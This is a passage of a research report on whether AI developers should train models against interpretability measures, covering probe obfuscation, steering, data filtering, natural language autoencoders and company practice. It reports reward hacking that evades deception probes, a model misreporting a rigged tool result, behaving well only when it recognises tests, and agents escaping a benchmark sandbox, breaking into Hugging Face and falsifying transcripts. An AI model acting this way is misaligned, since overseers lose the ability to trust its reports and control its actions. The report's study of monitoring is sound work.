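Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the steering conflicted with the data. Some preference pairs taught the model to comply, while the steering was meant to teach it to refuse, and training could fit the data by making the refusal direction matter less. In a second version, they added the refusal direction while the model processed the *rejected* responses, many of which were refusals. DPO makes rejected responses less probable, but with the vector supplying the refusal, there was less pressure on the weights to shift away from refusing, as in preventative steering. This version worked better and left the refusal vector usable.

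The experiment measured whether a direction still controls behaviour, not whether a probe can still read it. A probe might still separate refusals from other answers along a direction that no longer affects behaviour. Even so, the result is evidence that steering can damage a tool somebody might want to use later. It also suggests that steering does less harm when it pushes the model in the same direction as the training data than when it pushes against them. On that reasoning, CAFT is more worrying than preventative steering, because CAFT blocks something the data push the model towards.

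### Tracing behaviour to training data

Developers can also use internals to change the training data while leaving the training procedure alone. Bhalla and colleagues built a method that predicts what a model will learn from a preference dataset when trained with DPO. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

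They ran the autoencoder over both responses in each pair and grouped features that tend to occur together. They also grouped pairs whose responses cover similar topics. For a group of pairs $B_k$ and a group of features $m$, they then computed

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B_k}[u_{i,m}] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B_k}[u_{i,m}],$$

where $u_{i,m}$ measures how much more the features appear in the preferred response of pair $i$ than in the rejected one. If features for compliance have an average $u$ of 0.30 in pairs about illicit fiction and 0.05 elsewhere, $\Delta$ is 0.25, and one would expect DPO to make the model more compliant on such requests in particular. Subtracting the average elsewhere matters because preferred responses may be longer, which makes almost any feature more frequent in them.

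Across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed when the team ran DPO ($R^2 = 0.9$). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$), partly because such prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

In September 2026 Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, described how Goodfire had traced the loss of refusals to individual examples in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. The method also showed that training on Dolci had made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, a behaviour that developers would be unlikely to test for.

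According to Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging*, training on the corrected dataset improved both safety and general performance. However, removing bad examples can only stop a model from learning a behavior, not teach it the opposite. In Goodfire's earlier study of OLMo 2, swapping the labels of the flagged pairs reduced harmful responses by 78%, compared with 63% for removing the pairs. Bhalla and colleagues likewise found that filtering was less reliable than including a score for the concept in the preference objective. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only including the score fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

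Selecting data with a probe can also remove more than intended. When the team filtered out tokens that a linear probe associated with one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model also used other kinds less. The probe had apparently learned to detect heavy formatting in general.

Refusal may also be an unusually easy case. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports experiments on OLMo 3 7B with a small sample of its supervised fine-tuning data. Many broad behaviours came back even when the model trained only on coding or only on reasoning examples. Refusal was the main exception. The best guess in the post is that no small set of examples teaches the other behaviours, and that they appear once training shifts the model into acting like an assistant. Goodfire's own results fit this. On four narrower behaviours, including the fan fiction, the best intervention reduced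 all of them on average, but only the reduction in made-up web links was statistically significant. The fan fiction persisted after filtering, and the team found a much larger set of similar examples in data from the previous training stage.

Data selection is probably the least likely to make later probes unreliable, because the model being trained has no influence on the scores and no penalty or steering acts on its activations. In Goodfire's test with the refusal vector, models trained on filtered data kept a usable direction. But as with preference labels, the probe's mistakes stay in the data, so an auditor should use a different probe from the one that selected it.

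Changing the training data can make a model's internals harder to interpret, even if nobody uses them in training. *Model organisms* are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares how easily interpretability tools can find the flaw after different kinds of training. In a brief test on one planted behaviour, regenerating the training data by another procedure made the behaviour consistently harder to find, though by widely varying amounts. It also changed which training method made the behaviour easiest to find. A drop in a probe's performance after steering or filtering is therefore weak evidence against the method, unless researchers also test the probe on a model trained on comparable data without that method.

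## When do researchers accept training on internals, and what would they hold back?

Hardly anyone defends training on internals without limits. Researchers disagree about whether the evidence must come from the developers who want to use a method or the critics who want to forbid it, and about which checks developers must keep out of training.

### The burden of proof

Mowshowitz's rule forbids developers to train on any technique they use to find out what a model is doing. The best practical argument for such a flat rule comes from Bronson Schoen, in a comment on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Schoen says that companies assume a training method causes no obfuscation until somebody shows that it does. In his account, Anthropic originally optimised against the chain of thought, and OpenAI had to write a paper to establish that such training causes obfuscation.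 He adds that OpenAI still uses deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason in writing about safety rules, without having shown that this method avoids the problem.

If a technique seemed to cure reward hacking, Schoen would therefore expect companies to use it even without a held-out detector they trusted. A flat ban prevents this because it applies to each new method without requiring evidence about it first.

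Nanda replied that evidence of obfuscation is easy to get. Even if a company never looked for it, an outsider could, and he would probably give the project to a trainee. But he would want more than that before accepting a ban. Critics would have to show either that the technique fails at its job and has merely broken the evaluation, or that the tool it breaks is useful and important. They could easily show that the chain of thought is useful and important, because anyone can read it. Among tools that use internals, Nanda thought in February 2026 that only probes for detecting misuse had proved important.

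An immature tool can't meet that standard. If developers may train on any measure that hasn't yet proved its worth, they could spoil it before anyone finds out what it is good for. But under the ban, a developer who can see a fault only in the activations could never train against it directly, however well the method had worked in experiments.

### Is a ban on internals arbitrary?

Nanda calls the ban on training on internals an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning that critics hold internals to a standard they don't apply to the rest of training. By convention, developers train on behaviour, avoid training on the chain of thought and don't bother with internals. He sees no fundamental reason to treat behaviour and internals differently, and thinks whether to train on internals depends on facts nobody has established. Internals might also specify some goals better than outputs can, such as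 getting a model to act for the right reasons and not only because it knows somebody is watching.

Schoen's argument for a held-out check addresses the charge of arbitrariness, but it justifies reserving only some internal measures. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes the stricter view of John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. He objects even to training against detectors of bad outputs, because this rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. His position is consistent, so it also avoids the charge of arbitrariness, but a company that adopted it would have to give up much of its post-training.

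In his essay, Nanda defends research on these methods but says he does not know whether using them on frontier models would do more good than harm. He guesses that opponents of the research believe that the methods are likely to do harm and that studying them makes companies likely to adopt them. He doubts the second belief because of the work involved in changing a frontier training system. Commenters worried that Goodfire would sell such methods to frontier companies. Nanda answered that a company wouldn't pay much more than the cost of rediscovering the work, which he put at about $25 million at most. This implies that a frontier company could copy a published method fairly cheaply, so his answer is less reassuring about the research than about Goodfire's business.

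He also thinks the damage depends on what a developer trains for. Training a model to write code without needless error handling, or to adapt to a user's language, would probably do little harm to later audits. Training against reward hacking might make deception in general harder to detect. If he is right, the uses of internals that would help safety most also put audits at most risk.

### Training on some measures and keeping others back

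Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, agrees in a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* that there is no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on other proxies. Good behaviour in training, he reasons, is also only a proxy for good behaviour when the stakes are high. But he thinks developers must keep at least one test that reveals what the model is really thinking, and never train on it or on anything remotely like it. He considers the chain of thought the best candidate and would prefer to have several such tests.

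Under Schoen's argument, internals are the last thing a developer should train on, whereas Kokotajlo's would allow training on a probe as long as the developer doesn't train on the written reasoning. The better choice depends on how much of its reasoning the model still writes down.

Kokotajlo's rule is hard to follow because it forbids training not only on the test but on "anything remotely like it". The post's author replied that it might be difficult to get good reasoning in high-stakes situations without ever training on something close to it. The more closely a test matches what developers care about, the more useful training the rule forbids.

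Some defenders of the conditional position also set conditions on the training itself:

- gradients do not pass through the probe;
- the KL penalty and the probe penalty are both strong enough;
- the model can find an honest way to earn a high reward;
- measures that aren't closely correlated with the probe stay out of training.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* supports the condition on penalties. When both penalties were high enough, all four models in the study stayed honest and passed as many tests as models that had no incentive to cheat. The range of safe settings may be narrower elsewhere, since Wong and colleagues' largest penalty often produced models that gave mostly wrong answers. The condition about honest solutions fits the contrast between Goodfire's success in reducing hallucination and the failure on arithmetic puzzles. Developers may not know in advance whether a model can find an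 honest solution, especially on tasks at the limit of its ability.

Kaufmann and colleagues, cited in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, make a similar distinction for written reasoning. They split the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the chain of thought. They predicted that training would make the reasoning harder to monitor when the two parts conflict, but not when they are unrelated or aligned. In their experiments, conflicting rewards did make the reasoning harder to monitor, and models also had difficulty optimising them.

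Developers could also train on several different kinds of measures at once, so that good behaviour is easier to learn than a way around all of them. When Anthropic trained a model on a hidden task against monitors of both its output and its reasoning, the model couldn't use its reasoning to do better without alerting the reasoning monitor. Josh Levy noted that in OpenAI's coding experiment, the monitor used in training read the model's reasoning but not its actions. He thinks monitoring both might have made it easier for the model to solve the problems honestly. However, each measure used in training leaves developers with one fewer to hold back for evaluation.

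### How shallow is the measure?

In another version of the conditional position, the harm depends on how much a model can change what is being measured without impairing its own reasoning. A linear probe measures one direction in the model's activations, and the model may be able to do the same work without using that direction. If a measure captured structure that the model's reasoning relied on, evading it would make the model worse at its task, so training would be less likely to teach the model to evade it.

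The strength of the incentive to misbehave also matters. Resisting shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so a linear probe would be a poor choice for training a model not to do it. A deeper measure, one whose features are harder to change than the misbehaviour itself, might safely steer a model away from a bad habit it doesn't need, particularly early in training. Nobody has established that current tools are deep in this sense, so anyone who proposes such training should have to explain why their measure would be. A measure that did resist optimisation would also be the best one to keep for the audit.

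Another condition is the order of training. *Don't you mean "the most conditionally forbidden technique?"* argues that developers should not train a model for capabilities after training it to be harmless and honest. The order plausibly matters because later training on tasks with loopholes rewards cheating again, in a model that has already practiced satisfying the measure.

A developer's response to a detection also affects how strongly training pushes the model to obfuscate. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests having a language model describe the misbehaviour at several levels of generality, deriving principles from those descriptions, and training the misbehaving model to follow them. According to the post, this should cause less obfuscation than penalising each flagged response, though that is a judgement rather than an experimental result. If a model is caught scheming,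 meaning that it deliberately and secretly works against its developers, the post recommends not deploying it.

### Byrnes and the separation of beliefs from desires

Steven Byrnes accepts the strict rule against training on internals for language models, but not for every kind of AI. He argues in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* that the human brain already does a form of this training, and he uses compassion as his example. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so some innate reward must respond to particular activity inside the brain's learned model of the world.

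To explain why this doesn't defeat itself, he offers a simplified model in which the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. Desires act roughly like a linear function that scores how good a thought or plan is. The compassion signal reads the beliefs, but the reward it produces changes the desires, so it doesn't directly change the beliefs it reads. A language model uses the same weights for both beliefs and desires.

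His defence therefore applies only to systems that keep the two apart. He would extend it to ordinary language models only if interpretability were good enough to detect any problematic thought, which he considers unlikely.

The separation doesn't work perfectly in people either. Byrnes suggests that someone who finds innate social reactions overwhelming may learn to avoid triggering them, for example by avoiding eye contact. That person can still understand that somebody is angry without having the innate reaction, much as a probe can stop responding to a fact that the model still represents.

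One commenter on the post suggested building the separation into a language model by letting rewards based on internals update only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter conceded that such weights may not exist, and that nobody knows how to create them without losing performance. Another commenter proposed letting training rewrite the model's prompt instead of its weights, then having people read the final prompt. The model has to understand the prompt to follow it, so people can probably understand it too, at least with present models.

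### Goodfire's closed loop

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by co-founder Tom McGrath, makes the most ambitious case for training on internals. He thinks developers now work by guess and check. They choose data and rewards, train, test the result, adjust and start again. He would rather use what engineers call closed-loop control, observing what each example is about to teach the model and deciding whether it should learn that.

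Suppose a training text solves arithmetic problems in pirate slang. A model trained on many such texts gets better at mathematics and also starts talking like a pirate. To see both lessons, Goodfire breaks the update into the features of a sparse autoencoder. For each feature $f$, the calculation in the essay amounts to

$$a_f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{f,t}\,(d_f \cdot g_t),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $z_{f,t}$ is how strongly the feature is active at token $t$, $d_f$ is its direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient at that token's point in the residual stream. A large value, positive or negative, means that the example puts strong pressure on the feature. A person could then keep the mathematics and reject the slang, or a language model with a written constitution could make such choices for every example.

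Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because training still rewards slang and the model learns another way to produce it. McGrath says other algorithms can make the selection without working against the training data. He names preventative steering and CAFT among his inspirations, though both have had mixed results so far.

Critics object that the method differs from penalising bad thoughts only if developers can correctly interpret every component of the update. Otherwise, they argue, the training pressure moves into whatever developers don't understand. They also value the guess-and-check loop that McGrath wants to replace because, although it is slow, it gives some assurance that nobody has optimised the model's internals to look good.

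McGrath acknowledges the danger of losing interpretability as an independent test and suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training tools run constantly, so they have to use little compute, and he would use sparse autoencoders and similar methods for them. A company needs to test a finished model thoroughly only once before release, so it can use activation oracles and give automated investigators plenty of time. He describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier training run.

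He also sees a limit to this plan. The most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, so a model that came to represent something differently could escape several of them at once. He would therefore reserve the most expressive tools for testing.

### When are two checks independent?

Two checks can fail together because they share blind spots from the start, or because training against one also makes the other worse.

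For shared blind spots, suppose two probes each miss a share $q$ of lies, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. The share of lies that both miss is

$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q).$$

If two probes each miss a share $q = 0.1$ of lies and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of lies. If the correlation $\rho$ between their misses is 0.5, both miss 5.5%. When a developer trains on one of the probes, the lies that remain will mostly be ones that this probe misses. The other probe misses a share $q + \rho(1-q)$ of those, which is 55% in this example, compared with 10% of lies before training, even though the probe itself has not changed.

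Developers can't find independent checks just by picking monitors that disagree. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) reports that better monitors agree with each other more, and that the apparent diversity among weak monitors is largely scattered error.

Measurements on text give some idea of how much two checks can overlap. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave misleading hints to open reasoning models and looked for signs of the hints' influence in the reasoning and the visible answer. When the reasoning acknowledged a hint, the answer did not mention it 55.4% of the time. In 11.8% of all influenced cases, neither acknowledged it. If answers rarely mention a hint that the reasoning leaves out, reading the reasoning would reveal about 88 of every 100 influenced cases, and reading the answer would reveal about 39, nearly all of them among those 88. Reading the answer as well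 would then add almost nothing. The paper suggests that probes or other activation monitors may be needed for the cases that leave no trace in the text.

How much can activations add? *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares the best possible monitor of the reasoning with the best possible monitor that also sees the activations. The difference between them depends on how much the activations reveal about the property $Y$ beyond what the prompt $X$ and the written reasoning $Z_T$ already do. One can write this as the conditional mutual information $I(Y; Z_L \mid X, Z_T)$, where $Z_L$ stands for the activations. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then gives

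$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; Z_L \mid X, Z_T)},$$

with the information measured in nats. If the activations add 0.02 nats, they can improve accuracy by at most ten percentage points. A probe is therefore most useful as a reserve when the model leaves a lot unwritten. Real text monitors fall short of the best possible one, so a probe can help more in practice than this limit suggests.

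There is less evidence on whether training against one check also degrades others. *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against*, a 2026 research note by Joey Yudelson from work at Aether Research, found that training against a language-model monitor sometimes degrades a deception probe, and vice versa. In Wong and colleagues' coding runs, text judges not used in training lost most of the accuracy that the training judge lost. A check may therefore degrade even if it reads something different from the check used in training.

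### Probes fitted to other data, and probes fitted again

A second probe is the easiest check to hold back. A developer can fit it to different examples, to a different layer, or after training. An experiment in *The Obfuscation Atlas* suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the timing.

The researchers had a model write Python functions and let it see the test that would score them. Because of a penalty on length, hardcoding the expected result earned the highest reward. The reward did not include a probe. Over training, the AUC of general deception probes, fitted to data from other tasks, fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. Probes fitted after training were among those that did badly. But a new probe fitted to examples of this particular kind of cheating had an AUC of 1.00.

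An AUC below 0.5 means that a probe tends to score the cheating as more honest than the honest work. The share of responses in which the model called such code acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%, so it may have stopped treating this shortcut as deceptive. In that case, the general probes were still detecting what the model represented as deception, but this no longer matched what its developers considered deceptive.

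Auditors can refit an accurate probe for a fault they already know how to recognise, but for an unknown fault they have to rely on general probes, which may fail after ordinary training. Hollinsworth and colleagues' new probes missed spontaneous lies, which also suggests that refitting on the same labels doesn't solve this problem.

### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no labelled examples of the fault. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it, under 500 tokens long. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the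 average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\,\big],$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description, $\mathrm{AV}$ the verbalizer and $\mathrm{AR}$ the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and earns more reward for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction. If a description leaves out something important, the reconstruction suffers, so training pushes the verbalizer to put the contents of the activation into words.

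The loss doesn't require those words to be true, or even readable, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and used a KL penalty to keep the verbalizer's output readable. After this initial fine-tuning, the reconstructions typically explained 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and the finished autoencoders explained 60–80%.

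The two copies could have developed a private code, so the team tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### What they found in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

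Another case concerned misreported results. The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool for running code, rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. They referred to deception only where the model stated its answer, so the team concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Attribution graphs, a separate method that estimates which features caused an output, also indicated that the model had computed 491 in advance and given it more weight than the tool's result.

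In the audit, the researchers also looked for unspoken awareness of being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any of them referred to a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and treated that as the approximate noise level. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

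Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the team checked whether the measure changed as expected. Adding a vector for "this is a test" to the activations raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on every one, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

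These findings partly answer Nanda's complaint that interpretability had not yet been shown to work as a test. The language case is the most convincing because it led the researchers to a fault in the training data that they could confirm without the autoencoder. The results on test awareness are less precise. The autoencoder flagged fewer transcripts than a reader of the text did on an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

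### Would an autoencoder make a good reserve?

An autoencoder can draw attention to something nobody thought to ask about, whereas an activation oracle answers specific questions, and the wording of a question may suggest a plausible answer. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, rewording the question changed the oracles' scores by up to ten points in either direction.

The autoencoder's descriptions contain many false details, and further training did not reduce them. For example, a description of a passage on Korean history might name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These findings all come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check, unlike claims about what the model intends.

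The method also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to cover more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript, or to run it on every token during reinforcement learning. This makes a company less likely to put the tool into a reward, which is an advantage if the tool is meant to be held back as a check. Holding it back also fits McGrath's proposal to train with tools that need little compute and test with ones that need a lot.

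Autoencoders and probes probably have partly different blind spots. An autoencoder may be able to read information stored nonlinearly, which a linear probe would miss. But its verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, so it may fail to describe anything the model cannot put into words. One example might be the trigger of a planted backdoor, even where other tools can detect it. The choice of layer also affects what an autoencoder describes. On the model with a planted hidden motive, an autoencoder near the middle layer mentioned the motive, while an autoencoder two thirds of the way up described only some of the resulting habits.

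The Opus 4.6 audit did not test whether an autoencoder still works after the model is trained against a probe. The autoencoders seemed to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully. They have released their training code, so other researchers could fit an autoencoder to a model whose activations drifted under a probe penalty, as happened with some of Wong and colleagues' coding models. They could then check whether the autoencoder's descriptions still mention the model's cheating.

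## What have AI companies said and done?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all accidentally let graders see models' written reasoning during reinforcement learning. A company's position on written reasoning doesn't show how it uses internal measures, because it could keep graders from seeing the chain of thought and still reward low probe scores, or do the reverse. The public evidence about internals mostly concerns audits and monitoring. It comes from system cards (the reports that companies publish with new models), announcements by research teams, and an agreement between OpenAI and Goodfire.

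### Anthropic

According to Bronson Schoen, Anthropic originally optimised against the chain of thought. The exposures that Redwood Research criticised were accidental and affected 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

That could still be a lot of exposure. In a run of a million episodes, graders would have seen the reasoning in 80,000. One of Wong and colleagues' coding runs had 102,400 responses, which was enough for models to learn ways of cheating that a probe missed. The effect would also depend on what the graders scored.

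A similar accident with internals seems less likely, because graders read text and nobody would hand them a list of activations by mistake. Natural language autoencoders make one more plausible, since they turn activations into text descriptions. If a company stored those descriptions with its transcripts and gave a grader the whole record, the descriptions could influence the reward without anyone intending it.

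Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may soon reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes white-box monitoring (monitoring that reads activations) more urgent. Another reason is a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

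Lindsey wants to use interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, in both training and deployment. Developers could do this with or without putting a measure of the model's internals into the reward. The important difference is whether they respond to misaligned behaviour by penalising the model or by repairing the task it was exploiting.

Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If alignment training usually has narrow effects, then $c$, the share of misaligned models that training on a detector would correct, is probably low, which strengthens the case for keeping the detector for evaluation.

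### Internals in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good example of an internal measure that helped because it was used for testing. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, retell the case. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that represented being tested and subtracted it while the model answered:

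$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha v.$$

The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The subtraction removed only some of the model's awareness of the tests, so the rate with no awareness could be higher. It could also be lower, if the subtraction disturbed the model in other ways.

In the audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used natural language autoencoders to look for the same kind of unspoken suspicion. By the time of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a standard procedure for reviewing audit transcripts with interpretability tools. It released that model on 9 November 2026 together with Claude Fable 5.2. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

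*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card's description of the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

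cheema, a pseudonymous writer, complains that Anthropic's wording leaves the prevalence of this awareness unclear. A more serious complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size.

Awareness of being tested could make an audit greatly understate misbehaviour. Suppose an audit has 1,000 transcripts. The model's awareness of the test affects its choices in 430 of them, and it misbehaves in 10, all among the other 570. The measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. If, without noticing the test, the model would have misbehaved at the same rate in the 430 as in the 570, the overall rate would be about 1.8%. If it would have misbehaved in all 430, the rate would be 44%. The second assumption is extremely pessimistic, but the readouts alone can't rule it out. An experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 could narrow the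 range.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic allows the model to suspect it is being tested and asks it to behave consistently anyway. If the company instead penalised internal signs of suspicion, the 43% might fall without the model becoming less aware of tests, and comparisons between model versions would no longer be meaningful.

### OpenAI

In March 2025, OpenAI's researchers recommended that developers not penalise a model's chain of thought. OpenAI has since disclosed that it accidentally let graders score the chain of thought in some training runs. It also maintains that enough training pressure on the reasoning would make models harder to monitor.

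A model's written reasoning can become less informative even if developers leave it alone. A rule about graders can protect the reasoning a model writes down without making the model write down more of it. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lindsey cites this finding as a reason to invest in reading activations.

OpenAI monitors written reasoning, but it was not doing so during a breach in July 2026. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, had it been running.

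METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, but it could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. A search of OpenAI's 51-page report gave the same result.

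To use a probe, the investigators would have needed either the model or activations saved at the time. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. Even with the model, running a falsified transcript through it would give activations for the falsified text, which may differ from those the model had when it acted. Saved activations avoid this problem and take a moderate amount of storage. At two bytes per number, a 4,096-number vector from one layer takes about 8 kilobytes per token, or 8 gigabytes per million tokens. A company that wants to hold internals in reserve for checking incidents has to decide in advance what to save.

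### The agreement with Goodfire

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that the outside organisations Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce would work inside the company. Depending on the assessment, their access includes model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. OpenAI describes the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The findings will go primarily to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

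That wording leaves open whether probe scores enter the reward. Monitoring a training run could mean watching a probe's flags and stopping the run when the number of flags rises. Goodfire's real-time probes for reward hacking, published in September 2026, would suit this. Debugging could mean tracing a fault to individual training examples, as Goodfire did using Ai2's open data and training code. Neither use puts a score into the reward, but both let developers optimise against the measure over repeated rounds.

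"Alignment" is vague here, and could cover data selection, steering during training, a reward penalty, or none of these. Outsiders would need to know which to judge whether OpenAI's internal measures still work as independent checks.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme, may be able to answer part of that question. It says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. The team's access includes records of training interventions, according to the description Mowshowitz quotes. Those records could reveal whether OpenAI had used a monitor in training.

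As its part of the programme, METR will sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Testing the same probe or text monitor on early and late checkpoints would show whether its accuracy fell during training, but METR hasn't committed to that test.

Apollo Research plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo's researchers can publish something they learn from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently.

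Critics consider the access too narrow. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

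The missing messages could matter especially for internal measures, because engineers may well discuss adding a probe to a reward for weeks before anyone writes a document about it.

### A supplier that OpenAI wanted to buy

Before it signed the agreement, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. According to an account Mowshowitz relays, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell.

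Mowshowitz thinks the new arrangement looks a lot like contract work, although he is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. Apollo Research's task is to reach a public judgement about OpenAI. Goodfire writes mainly for the people who train the models, who want their models to improve. That isn't improper, but it makes Goodfire less like an auditor than the label it shares with Apollo, "embedded assessor", suggests.

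Even before the agreement, critics worried that Goodfire would help frontier companies use internals in training in exchange for money, and so spoil the tools that auditors need. One commenter on Nanda's February 2026 essay could not see how else investors expected Goodfire to make more than $1.2 billion in future profits. Nanda answered that reliable scientific discoveries could be lucrative, and that some investors make very speculative bets on interpretability. He was fairly sure, from talking to Goodfire, that selling training methods to frontier companies was not its main plan, and he noted that it had already found clients for scientific work.

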